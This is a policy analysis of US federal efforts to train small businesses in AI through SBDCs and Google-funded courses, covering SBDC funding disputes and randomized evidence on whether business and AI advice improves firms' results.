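These five modules cover the everyday work Scholten talked about at the House markup better than the AI for Main Street Act does. None is mainly about comparing suppliers or deciding not to use a tool, though an adviser may learn some of that from them.

The modules are free to everyone in the network. Advisers can also earn a certificate in person at the annual conference, where each center has a limited number of places. To attend, they must finish the five modules and Google's AI Essentials course, according to America's SBDC.

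The association offers business owners a different course, the Google AI Professional Certificate, for free. Google experts teach it, and an owner can finish it in under 10 hours. The exercises include making marketing images, analyzing data and building a simple app by describing it to an AI model. Everyone who enrolls also gets three months of free access to two Google subscriptions, Workspace Business Standard and AI Pro. After that, owners who have come to rely on the subscriptions will presumably have to pay for them or move their files and work elsewhere.

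Some centers have added their own courses. The University of Georgia's SBDC worked with three computer science professors at Valdosta State University on a course for rural firms. Robbie Parks, one of the nine experts on the national committee, helped design and teach it, according to the UGA SBDC. A center without a computer science department nearby would find this harder to copy.

### How many firms AI U has reached

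According to its program page, America's SBDC planned to offer training and other AI resources to more than 100,000 clients and to begin larger-scale training in spring 2025. That number is more than a third of the clients the network serves in a year, and Google would pay about $100 for each.

The association does not appear to have published a count of the clients it has reached with AI training. Its March 2026 announcement describes the courses but gives no enrollment figures. America's SBDC's *2026 annual report* (2026) gives figures for clients, advising hours, jobs and loans but none for AI. The association held an online "AI Day" on July 16, 2026, where two business owners and three advisers talked about how they use AI. The event page, America's SBDC's *Celebrate the Network's Innovation* (2026), offers success stories but no totals.

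The most reliable figure available is therefore the 180 staff trained in Atlanta, who were advisers rather than business owners. AI U may be a good foundation for the AI for Main Street Act, as the bill's supporters say, but Congress has no public data on how many firms have used it or what they gained, and the bill would not require such data.

### Google's program with the Chamber

Google's next large gift for small-business training came in October 2025, when Google.org pledged $5 million to the US Chamber of Commerce and its foundation for a program called Small Business B(AI)sics, according to Google's *New funding and training to support U.S. small business growth*. The program aims to train 40,000 owners over three years, according to the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber and U.S. Chamber Foundation Launch Small Business B(AI)sics Initiative* (2025). The pledge works out to $125 per owner.

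The free courses opened on April 29, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced that owners can take them online or attend workshops at local chambers of commerce, and that the program also offers guides. A bakery owner could take a Google course through her SBDC, a Google-funded course through her local chamber, or Google's own free workshop on its website.

If both programs met their targets without overlap, they would reach 140,000 firms, about 0.4 percent of the country's roughly 36 million small businesses. Most of those small businesses have no employees, and many have no use for a course. Even so, neither program is large enough to change the national adoption figures by itself.

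### Google's influence on the lessons

Google pays for AI U, supplies a required course for certified advisers and teaches the course for owners. A Google employee spoke at AI Day about what the company offers small businesses. The SBA listed the event on its calendar as *ASBDC AI Day Virtual Summit*.

None of this proves that advisers favor Google's products. SBDC staff developed the current modules, and an adviser who understands one company's chatbot can apply most of that knowledge to another's. The association says it aims to help advisers identify the tools that suit each client. Without the gift, the network would probably have started later and trained fewer people.

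The risk is greater for owners who only take the certificate course. They learn on Google's products, get a free trial of them, and may never talk to an adviser who could suggest a cheaper product or none. The AI-WISE Act's neutrality rule would not change this, because it covers only the SBA's own material. America's SBDC could reduce the risk at little expense by listing comparable courses from other companies next to Google's and telling owners what the subscriptions cost after the trial.

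### What Congress gives the centers

Congress has raised funding for SBDCs slowly. They received $117 million in fiscal 2016 and $140 million in each of fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Administration (SBA) Funding* (2026). The exception was fiscal 2020, when pandemic aid brought the total to $327 million. The $150 million for fiscal 2026 is 7 percent more than in fiscal 2023, an increase that probably doesn't make up for inflation.

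The SBDCs are one of 16 programs in the SBA's budget for "entrepreneurial development", which also covers Women's Business Centers, SCORE and several grant programs. The table shows how differently the president and Congress have treated them:

| Proposal or law | SBDCs | All 16 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, enacted | $140 million | $316.8 million |
| Fiscal 2025, enacted | $140 million | $316.8 million |
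| Fiscal 2026, president's request | $150 million | $150 million |
| Fiscal 2026, House committee | $150 million | $289.6 million |
| Fiscal 2026, Senate committee | $140 million | $316.8 million |
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | $150 million | $330 million |
| Fiscal 2027, president's request | $0 | $21.4 million |

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration wanted to keep only the SBDCs and called the other 15 programs duplicative. Congress kept all 16 and gave the SBDCs a $10 million increase. The SBA had asked for that increase in May 2025, almost five months before Alford introduced his bill, so it was not meant to pay for the AI duty.

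A year later the administration proposed ending the SBDC grants too and keeping only the programs for veterans. It said its budget would eliminate programs that waste money on "failed business counseling and training programs", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration's FY2027 Small Business Administration (SBA) Budget Request* (2026). If Congress agreed, the AI for Main Street Act would have almost no effect, because the duty it would create is attached to the grants.

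The House Appropriations Committee disagreed and approved its own bill for fiscal 2027 by 34 votes to 28 on April 22, 2026, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act* (2026). It sent the bill, H.R. 8495, to the full House two days later, according to GovInfo's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). The bill would provide $286 million for entrepreneurial development, $44 million less than in fiscal 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary, *Financial Services and General Government*. The summary doesn't give the SBDCs' share, but an even cut across all the programs would leave the centers with $130 million. They might get more, because the committee's bill for fiscal 2026 increased their funding while cutting several other programs.

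The matter was still undecided in mid-July, when the SBA Administrator, Kelly Loeffler, appeared before the subcommittee that writes the agency's budget. Its Republican chairman, Dave Joyce, contrasted the administration's proposal for a $172 million rural fund with Congress's practice of funding each program separately. "Neither is the right or wrong answer," he said, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Oversight Hearing* (2026). Alford, who sponsored the new duty, also sits on that subcommittee, so he has more say than most members over whether the centers get money to carry it out.

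Congress can also pay for a single center's technology work through an earmark, money for a project that a member has requested. In fiscal 2026 it set aside $885,000 for the University of Connecticut's SBDC to help the state's small firms with "digital transformation", according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Giving each of the 63 networks the same amount would cost about $56 million, more than a third of the SBDC appropriation.

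### Money that arrived late

The White House budget office released half of the $150 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 immediately, a quarter on April 1 and a quarter on July 1, according to two schedules in OpenOMB's *Entrepreneurial Development Programs*. The SBA usually reimburses centers for work they have already done, so their hosts have to cover the costs until the SBA pays.

Some hosts had to do so for a long time. In April 2026 eight Democratic senators wrote to Loeffler that, according to America's SBDC, the SBA had withheld at least $15 million in fiscal 2025 reimbursements from SBDCs. That is more than a tenth of the program's money for the year. In the letter, published by the Senate Small Business Committee (2026), they also objected that the SBA had frozen reimbursements to all its partners from March until at least the end of May while it upgraded its payment system.

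Minnesota and Colorado had separate funding problems. The SBA suspended payments to its partners in Minnesota in December 2025, citing a fraud investigation. According to a letter from the Colorado congressional delegation (2026), Colorado's network was still waiting in March 2026 for more than $2.25 million for the year, including a first installment that most networks had received by early February. The Journal's editorial *Our view* reported that the network had begun to reduce its services. The federal government had released $1.8 million by June 2, according to fundsforNGOs' *Federal Funding Restored for Colorado Small Business Development Center* (2026).

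The senators accused the SBA of targeting states that had voted against Trump. Loeffler denied at the July hearing that her agency was withholding funds. She said it had inherited $340 million in unpaid grants from the Biden administration, some dating from 2021, and had paid out $106.5 million of that after rebuilding the payment system (Office of Congressman Steny Hoyer, 2026). Her deputy for these programs gave a similar account a week later, telling the House Committee on Small Business that the old system had serious flaws in its records and controls (Fitzpatrick, 2026, *Testimony of Associate Administrator Paul Fitzpatrick*).

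An inherited backlog could explain some of the delays, but not Colorado's, because the delayed money there was for 2026. Faulty software is a more plausible reason for late payments in general, though it doesn't explain why most networks received their first installment months before Colorado did.

Fitzpatrick also said that the SBA's partners were "moving beyond one-size-fits-all workshops" to help owners find capital, enter new markets and join supply chains. He did not mention AI in his written testimony. If the AI for Main Street Act passed, his agency would negotiate the centers' yearly goals, and it might not make AI a high priority.

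### Dollars per client

In fiscal 2024, SBDCs served about 275,800 clients on $140 million in federal money, or about $508 per client. Local matching funds roughly double that. The $150 million for fiscal 2026 comes to a little over $4 for each of the country's 36 million small businesses. The centers can afford to spend hundreds of dollars per client only because fewer than one small business in 100 uses them each year.

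The number of clients has fallen. SBDCs counseled 325,773 in fiscal 2023, according to Legis1, a news service that summarizes a Congressional Research Service report. If the SBA counted clients the same way in both years, the number fell 15 percent in one year while the federal budget for the centers stayed the same. The centers may have room for people who want help with AI, or rising costs may have left them with fewer advisers. The SBA now publishes less about the program's results, Legis1 reports, which makes it harder to tell.

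Individual networks have small budgets. Kentucky's received $1.76 million from the SBA for 2023 and matched it, for a total of $3.5 million to serve the whole state, according to the SBA inspector general's audit, *Kentucky Small Business Development Center's Compliance with Cooperative Agreement Requirements* (2026). Colorado's network has 14 local centers. If the lead center kept nothing, the network's $2.25 million in federal money would give each local center about $160,000. With the match, a center of that size can employ perhaps three or four people, and one of them would have to become the AI specialist.

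### How centers took on cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the best-documented case of Congress adding a technical subject to the centers' work. Unlike the AI for Main Street Act, the 2022 law on cyber certification set a staffing minimum and allowed some reimbursement.

The Delaware SBDC, at the University of Delaware, had already created the North Star program to teach advisers about subjects such as phishing, passwords, data privacy and cyber insurance. Advisers across the country can now take the course for free, and it had trained more than 235 of them when Government Technology reported on it. If all 63 lead centers took part and each needed five certified employees, they would need 315 in total. Smaller networks need fewer, so 235 may have been close to enough.

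Funding for the certification has been less orderly. On August 10, 2026, the SBA invited bids to run it for two years, and only Delaware, Michigan and Ohio could apply, according to the SBA's *Cyber Certification Program* (2026). The existing funding was due to run out on September 30. Bruce Purdy, who heads the SBA office that oversees the centers, explained in *Justification for posting the CYBER NOFO for less than 30 days* (2026) that the SBA would continue the certification with part of the money for a cybersecurity pilot program, which was also due to expire on September 30.

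Seven weeks before the deadline, the SBA was therefore using leftover money from a temporary pilot program to meet a permanent legal requirement. The pilot has received $3 million a year since fiscal 2021, but the House committee proposed ending it in fiscal 2026, and the president has proposed ending it in his last two budgets. The AI for Main Street Act would give centers a broader subject to cover without an equivalent fund.

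The cyber program also saved work, because one center wrote a course and the rest of the network used it instead of developing their own. AI U follows the same pattern, except that a company pays for it.

### Whether the centers could absorb the work

The public fight over the centers' money in 2026 was about whether to fund them at all, and hardly touched the AI duty. Still, the client figures allow a rough test of the supporters' case. Williams told the House that the centers are already "trusted advisers to local entrepreneurs" and that the bill builds on work "already underway", according to the Congressional Record. On this view, the network and the lessons already exist, and Congress only needs to make sure every center uses them.

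America's SBDC reports 272,679 clients and 1.2 million hours of advising, or about 4.4 hours per client. If one client in ten wanted two hours of help with AI, that would take about 54,500 hours, or 4.5 percent of the total. The same share of the $150 million appropriation is $6.8 million, less than the $10 million Congress added for fiscal 2026. Some of those hours would not be extra, because an adviser helping with a marketing plan might cover AI in the same meeting. Advisers may also save time by using AI themselves, as three of them discussed at AI Day.

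If AI became popular and half the clients wanted two hours of help with it each, that help would take up almost 23 percent of all advising time. That much demand is plausible, since owners who already use AI often report trouble with accuracy and with finding the right tools. The $10 million also has to cover higher salaries and rents, and networks must match it.

A center in that position can either give clients less help with loans, exporting and business plans, or send people with questions about AI to a free online course. The online course is much cheaper, and the bill would allow it. Google's course is the most readily available. Without new money, the most likely result at a busy center is that owners get more training from a company that sells AI, but little additional training from independent advisers.

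Congress could reduce that risk by having the SBA pay one or two centers to maintain an AI course for advisers, as it does for cybersecurity. The 2022 law allows $350,000 a year for cyber certification, about 0.2 percent of the SBDC appropriation. A similar sum for AI would not give any center another adviser, but the network could use it to keep its lessons up to date if Google stopped paying for them.

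## Whether advice and training help small firms

The sponsors of both bills assume that guidance helps small firms use AI better and get better results. No published study appears to have tested AI advice from an SBDC. The available evidence comes from evaluations of the centers' general advice, trials of business training and consulting, and a few recent trials of AI training. The evidence that advice gets firms to use technology is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more profitable.

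### Evaluations of SBDC advice

America's SBDC reports that its clients generated $5.1 billion in sales, or about $18,700 per client. It says that 96 percent of the businesses would recommend the centers and that more than two-thirds rate their counselor's knowledge as excellent. It also cites a study of long-term counseling by James Chrisman of Mississippi State University.

Clients evidently like the service. The sales figure is harder to interpret, because nobody knows what the same firms would have sold without advice. Comparing them with other firms doesn't solve the problem. If one café owner seeks advice because she wants to open a second location, and another is content with one, the first café will probably grow faster even if the advice is useless. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, notes that people who seek training may be more motivated than those who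 don't. The bias can also go the other way, since some owners ask for help only when their business is failing.

The SBA's *Impact Study of Entrepreneurial Development Resources* (2012) has this problem. It compared the survival of businesses whose owners had sought help in 2009 and 2010 with survival in a national panel of start-ups. It also broke down clients' survival by hours of counseling, which adds another bias, because firms that stay open longer have more time to accumulate hours whether or not the counseling helps.

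Surveys of AI users have a similar weakness. In *The Main Street AI Paradox*, a brief from the small-business association AEO, 92 percent of people who run a business alone and have adopted AI report a positive effect. Those who tried AI and found it useless have probably stopped using it and so are missing from that figure.

Government auditors have asked for better evidence for decades. In 1979, a year before Congress wrote the SBDC program into law, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could not assess the program's overall effectiveness because its scope was limited and the results were inconclusive. In 2012, GAO reviewed 52 federal programs for entrepreneurs and called for better tracking and more evaluations, according to *GAO Review of Entrepreneurial Assistance Programs* (2012), by the association America's SBDC. The association replied that its centers collect extensive performance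 data, but data on clients alone can't show what would have happened without the advice.

The SBA has repeated the omission in newer programs. GAO's *Small Business Pilot Program* found that the SBA had no plan to evaluate the results of a pilot that gave training and counseling to underserved owners. The SBA agreed to evaluate it.

### Trials of business training and consulting

A randomized trial avoids the selection problem by using a lottery to decide who is offered help. The two groups should then be equally motivated on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the help.

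The largest such trial of business training was Project GATE (Growing America through Entrepreneurship), which the Department of Labor and the SBA designed for the United States. It enrolled more than 4,000 people who wanted to start or expand a business. Those chosen by lottery were offered free training from SBDCs and other organizations.

Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman (2012) found in *Behind the GATE Experiment* that training temporarily increased business ownership and employment, but they found no lasting effect on ownership and no improvement in business performance. The short-run gain in ownership was relatively strong among people who were unemployed at the start. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarizes research on business support, reports that the trial found no effect on sales, earnings or number of employees.

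J-PAL's *Impacts of Subsidized Entrepreneurship Training in the United States* reports that the training cost about $1,321 per person and was probably not worth the money. SBDCs spend roughly $1,000 per client, including local matching funds.

GATE is the closest thing to a fair test of what SBDCs do, and it gives no reason to expect a few hours of general advice to raise a firm's sales. But it doesn't prove that the centers' advice is worthless. People who lost the lottery could still find help elsewhere, so the trial measured the effect of extra training. Many participants also had no business yet, while the AI bills are mainly for firms that already exist.

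More intensive help has done better. In Mexico, the economists Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar ran a trial with 432 small and medium-sized firms, some of which got a consultant for four hours a week for a year. Productivity rose, and five years later the firms offered consulting had about 57 percent more employees than the others. In India, Bloom and colleagues gave large textile firms five months of free management consulting, which raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year.

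An SBDC client gets about 4.4 hours of advice. The Mexican firms were supposed to get about 208 hours over the year, or 47 times as much, and the Indian consultants worked inside factories much bigger than a typical client's shop. The centers' advice does resemble consulting in that the adviser deals with one firm's problems. In *AI for social good*, a review for J-PAL, Marsheck says that traditional business training tends to have modest effects and that customized help can have larger ones. Nobody knows how much of that advantage remains when a firm gets only a few hours of help.

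A World Bank trial in Bulgaria, Poland and Slovakia is closer to the subject of the AI bills because it tested advice about technology. The World Bank's *Digitrans* presentation describes three groups of small and medium-sized firms, with more than 200 firms in each country. One group got a €2,000 voucher for digital tools, a second got the voucher and advice on technology and management, and a comparison group got neither.

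The voucher alone had a modest effect on firms' use of digital technology, and adding advice doubled that effect. About 70 percent of the firms with both used sophisticated digital tools in at least three parts of the business, compared with 57 percent of those with only the voucher. The advised firms also used AI more.

This is the best evidence that advisers can change how small firms use technology. But every group that got advice also got a voucher, while the centers would offer advice alone under the AI for Main Street Act. An owner with €2,000 to spend has a good reason to follow an adviser's recommendation soon. The presentation reports on technology use and changes in how firms work, but not on sales or profits.

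### Trials of AI training

A trial in the Czech Republic tested training similar to an SBDC workshop. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, reports that 307 firms expressed interest and 168 entered the lottery. The researchers invited 112 of them to group workshops between October 2024 and February 2025 and kept the other 56 as a control group. Owners practiced with ChatGPT and the design tool Canva Pro, and learned to use AI in marketing, sales, product development and finance.

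Marsheck reports an early result, apparently from this trial, that the trained firms' profits grew compared with those of similar firms. That is the most encouraging finding for the bills, but the review doesn't include the size of the gain, and the trial is small. If the standard deviation of profits among similar firms equaled the average profit, training would have to raise profits by about 46 percent for a simple comparison of 112 firms with 56 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Adjusting for each firm's earlier profits, which the researchers recorded, would make smaller effects detectable, but a modest gain would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

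The researchers also registered the trial ten weeks after the workshops ended, so outsiders can't easily check whether the researchers chose their measures of success before seeing any results.

*AI Business Applications Training and Business Outcomes* (Drydakis, 2025) followed 121 immigrant, disabled or non-heterosexual entrepreneurs in Britain through a longer course, lasting four months. After the training, their firms used more AI tools and used them more often, and this increase was associated with better business outcomes. The study doesn't establish cause and effect. An owner whose business is picking up may have more money and more reason to try new software.

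The largest effects come from a trial with 515 high-growth start-ups around the world. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested whether firms benefit from learning where to use AI. All the firms got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

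The firms that studied the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue of the control group. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment, but their demand for workers did not change. One start-up built an AI system to classify work, check compliance and price bids. It hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week program.

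These results suggest that examples from other firms may be more useful than another lesson on writing prompts. The AI for Main Street Act would allow such examples under "incorporating" AI into operations, and the AI-WISE Act would cover which tasks AI can do reliably. An adviser who has seen how 20 local firms use AI could also share those examples with the next firm.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Many start-ups have little revenue, so one new customer can double it, whereas a plumbing firm with a full calendar can't grow that way. The largest revenue gains went to firms at or above the 90th percentile, so a typical firm gained much less than the average. Because both groups got technical training, the trial can't show whether that training helped.

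### Owners with an AI adviser

Small firms may also ask a chatbot for business advice, with or without a center's help. Otis and four colleagues tested such advice in Kenya from May to November 2023 and reported the results in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 owners of businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Half got a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and half got business guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School. Four in five owners had never used generative AI, the researchers wrote in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

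The researchers found that the AI adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were doing poorly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse with it, and those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. According to Columbia Business School, weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could cost money without solving the firm's problem. Stronger owners tended to choose advice that suited their circumstances.

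This is an early result, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4. A better model might prompt the owner for the shop's margins before suggesting a discount. But the owner would still have to provide accurate information and decide what to do, so better models may reduce the harm without removing it.

In some narrower jobs, AI's effects have followed the opposite pattern. Marsheck describes a study of customer support agents in the Philippines and the United States, in which a chatbot suggested replies to customers. The less skilled agents improved most, while the quality of the most skilled agents' work fell slightly. A good reply to a common complaint is much the same for every customer, but whether a price cut saves or ruins a shop depends on the business. An SBDC adviser might do well to start a struggling owner on routine messages and discuss pricing in person.

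The Kenyan result also strengthens the case for human advisers. David Holtz, one of the researchers, says there is some evidence that adding human coaches can help owners who lack the expertise to judge AI's advice, though the trial did not test this. If he is right, a center that sends owners only to an online course and a chatbot would leave out the human help that the weakest firms most need. The AI-WISE Act's lessons on the limits of AI could help owners recognize doubtful advice, but an hour of lessons can't replace experience in running a business.

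AI can also choose training for owners. An AI tool used performance data to pick training materials for new sellers on a Chinese shopping site, and those sellers earned more revenue than sellers not offered any training, according to Marsheck. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the AI's choices and how much from getting training at all.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments at a large online retailer in which the effect of AI on sales varied widely by task. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3 percent, while AI that refined search queries raised them by 2.9 percent and AI-written product descriptions by 2.1 percent. The retailer had enough data to detect a gain of 2 percent, but a single shop would probably not notice one, so its owner would have to rely on someone else's tests to know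 which tools were worth paying for.

### Britain's software vouchers

Britain's Help to Grow: Digital program reached very few firms. The government planned to spend £296 million to get 100,000 small and medium-sized firms to adopt software for accounting, managing customer relationships and, later, selling online. It offered online advice and a voucher that covered half the cost of approved software, up to £5,000. Applications opened in January 2022 and were supposed to stay open until March 2025.

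The government closed the scheme to new applicants in February 2023, about a third of the way through its planned run. By then it had received 1,507 applications and issued 1,377 vouchers, of which firms had redeemed 830, according to RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023). The redeemed vouchers amounted to less than 1 percent of the target. In *Final opportunity for businesses to access Help to Grow*, the government said it could not justify the continued cost with so few firms taking part.

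In answer to a question, a minister first said that the UK government's software subsidy scheme had spent about £31.4 million, then withdrew that figure in a government letter. A review of the data suggested that the scheme had spent closer to £20 million, according to TechRadar's *UK government software subsidy scheme is an unsurprising failure so far*. Even at the lower figure, the scheme spent about £24,000 per redeemed voucher, nearly five times a voucher's maximum value.

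RSM UK Consulting found that many owners had never heard of the scheme. Applicants most often came to it through a company selling the software, as 27 percent did. Many of the firms that took part already understood digital technology and knew what they wanted, although the scheme was meant for those that didn't. Owners also complained that the choice of software was too narrow. The government had planned to add one-to-one advice but closed the scheme first.

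In a follow-up survey of participants, 75 percent said they would not have bought the software without the voucher, 60 percent said it saved time, and 35 percent reported higher sales. Only 106 firms answered, a response rate of 9 percent. The government had planned to measure the scheme's effect against a comparison group but dropped the plan when it closed the scheme early.

The SBDCs start from a much better position because they already have clients, local offices and ties to banks and chambers of commerce. They could raise AI with an owner who came in about a loan. But the British scheme also shows that free or subsidized help tends to attract firms that already want it. The AI for Main Street Act requires outreach only "to the extent practical", and the AI-WISE Act relies on the SBA and its partners to tell owners about a website. If few people visit the site, even excellent lessons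 could have almost no effect.

### How to test the bills fairly

Two trials already underway could help answer this question. One, in Britain, is testing AI support for small firms from December 2025 to the end of 2026. *AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025) lists revenue, new products and number of employees among the outcomes, and the researchers will use official company records as well as surveys. Every firm attends a half-day workshop, and some also get AI tools or help using them, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI adoption in SMEs*. Because all the firms attend the workshop, the trial can't show whether it is worthwhile, only whether the extra help is.

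*AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) describes a planned trial in Chile of a short online course that teaches marketing, inventory, record-keeping and financial planning through examples with AI. The course resembles what the SBA might publish under the AI-WISE Act. The trial was due to end in October 2026, and no results have turned up.

A test of the AI for Main Street Act would need a different design, because the act would require every center to offer help with AI, and centers could not refuse it to a control group. But a center can't invite all its clients at once, so the SBA could have several networks invite a random half of their clients to an AI session, while the other half could still ask for one. Researchers would compare all the invited firms, including those that didn't attend, with all the others. Leaving out the firms that didn't attend would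 bring back the selection problem.

This would take a large sample, assuming again that the standard deviation equals the average, this time for sales, and that AI advice raises a firm's sales by 10 percent. If everyone invited came and nobody else did, researchers would need about 1,600 firms in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the invitation raised attendance by only 25 percentage points, the average difference between the groups would shrink to 2.5 percent, and researchers would need about 25,000 firms in each group. The total of 50,000 is less than a fifth of the centers' clients, but too many to survey in detail. The researchers would have to use payroll or tax records, and the centers would probably need clients' consent because the law protects their names.

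A smaller trial could measure hours saved on a particular task, where the effect is likely to be larger than on sales. The control group should get the same amount of ordinary business advice, so that the trial separates the value of the AI content from the value of meeting an adviser. Researchers should also avoid treating adoption as success, because if they counted only new AI users, good advice not to use a useless tool would count as a failure.

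The AI-WISE Act would be cheaper to test. The SBA could give randomly chosen visitors to its learning platform the new lessons right away and give others the lessons a month later. During that month, it could show both groups a chatbot answer containing a serious mistake, such as advice to take a cut of workers' tips, and count how many owners in each group noticed.
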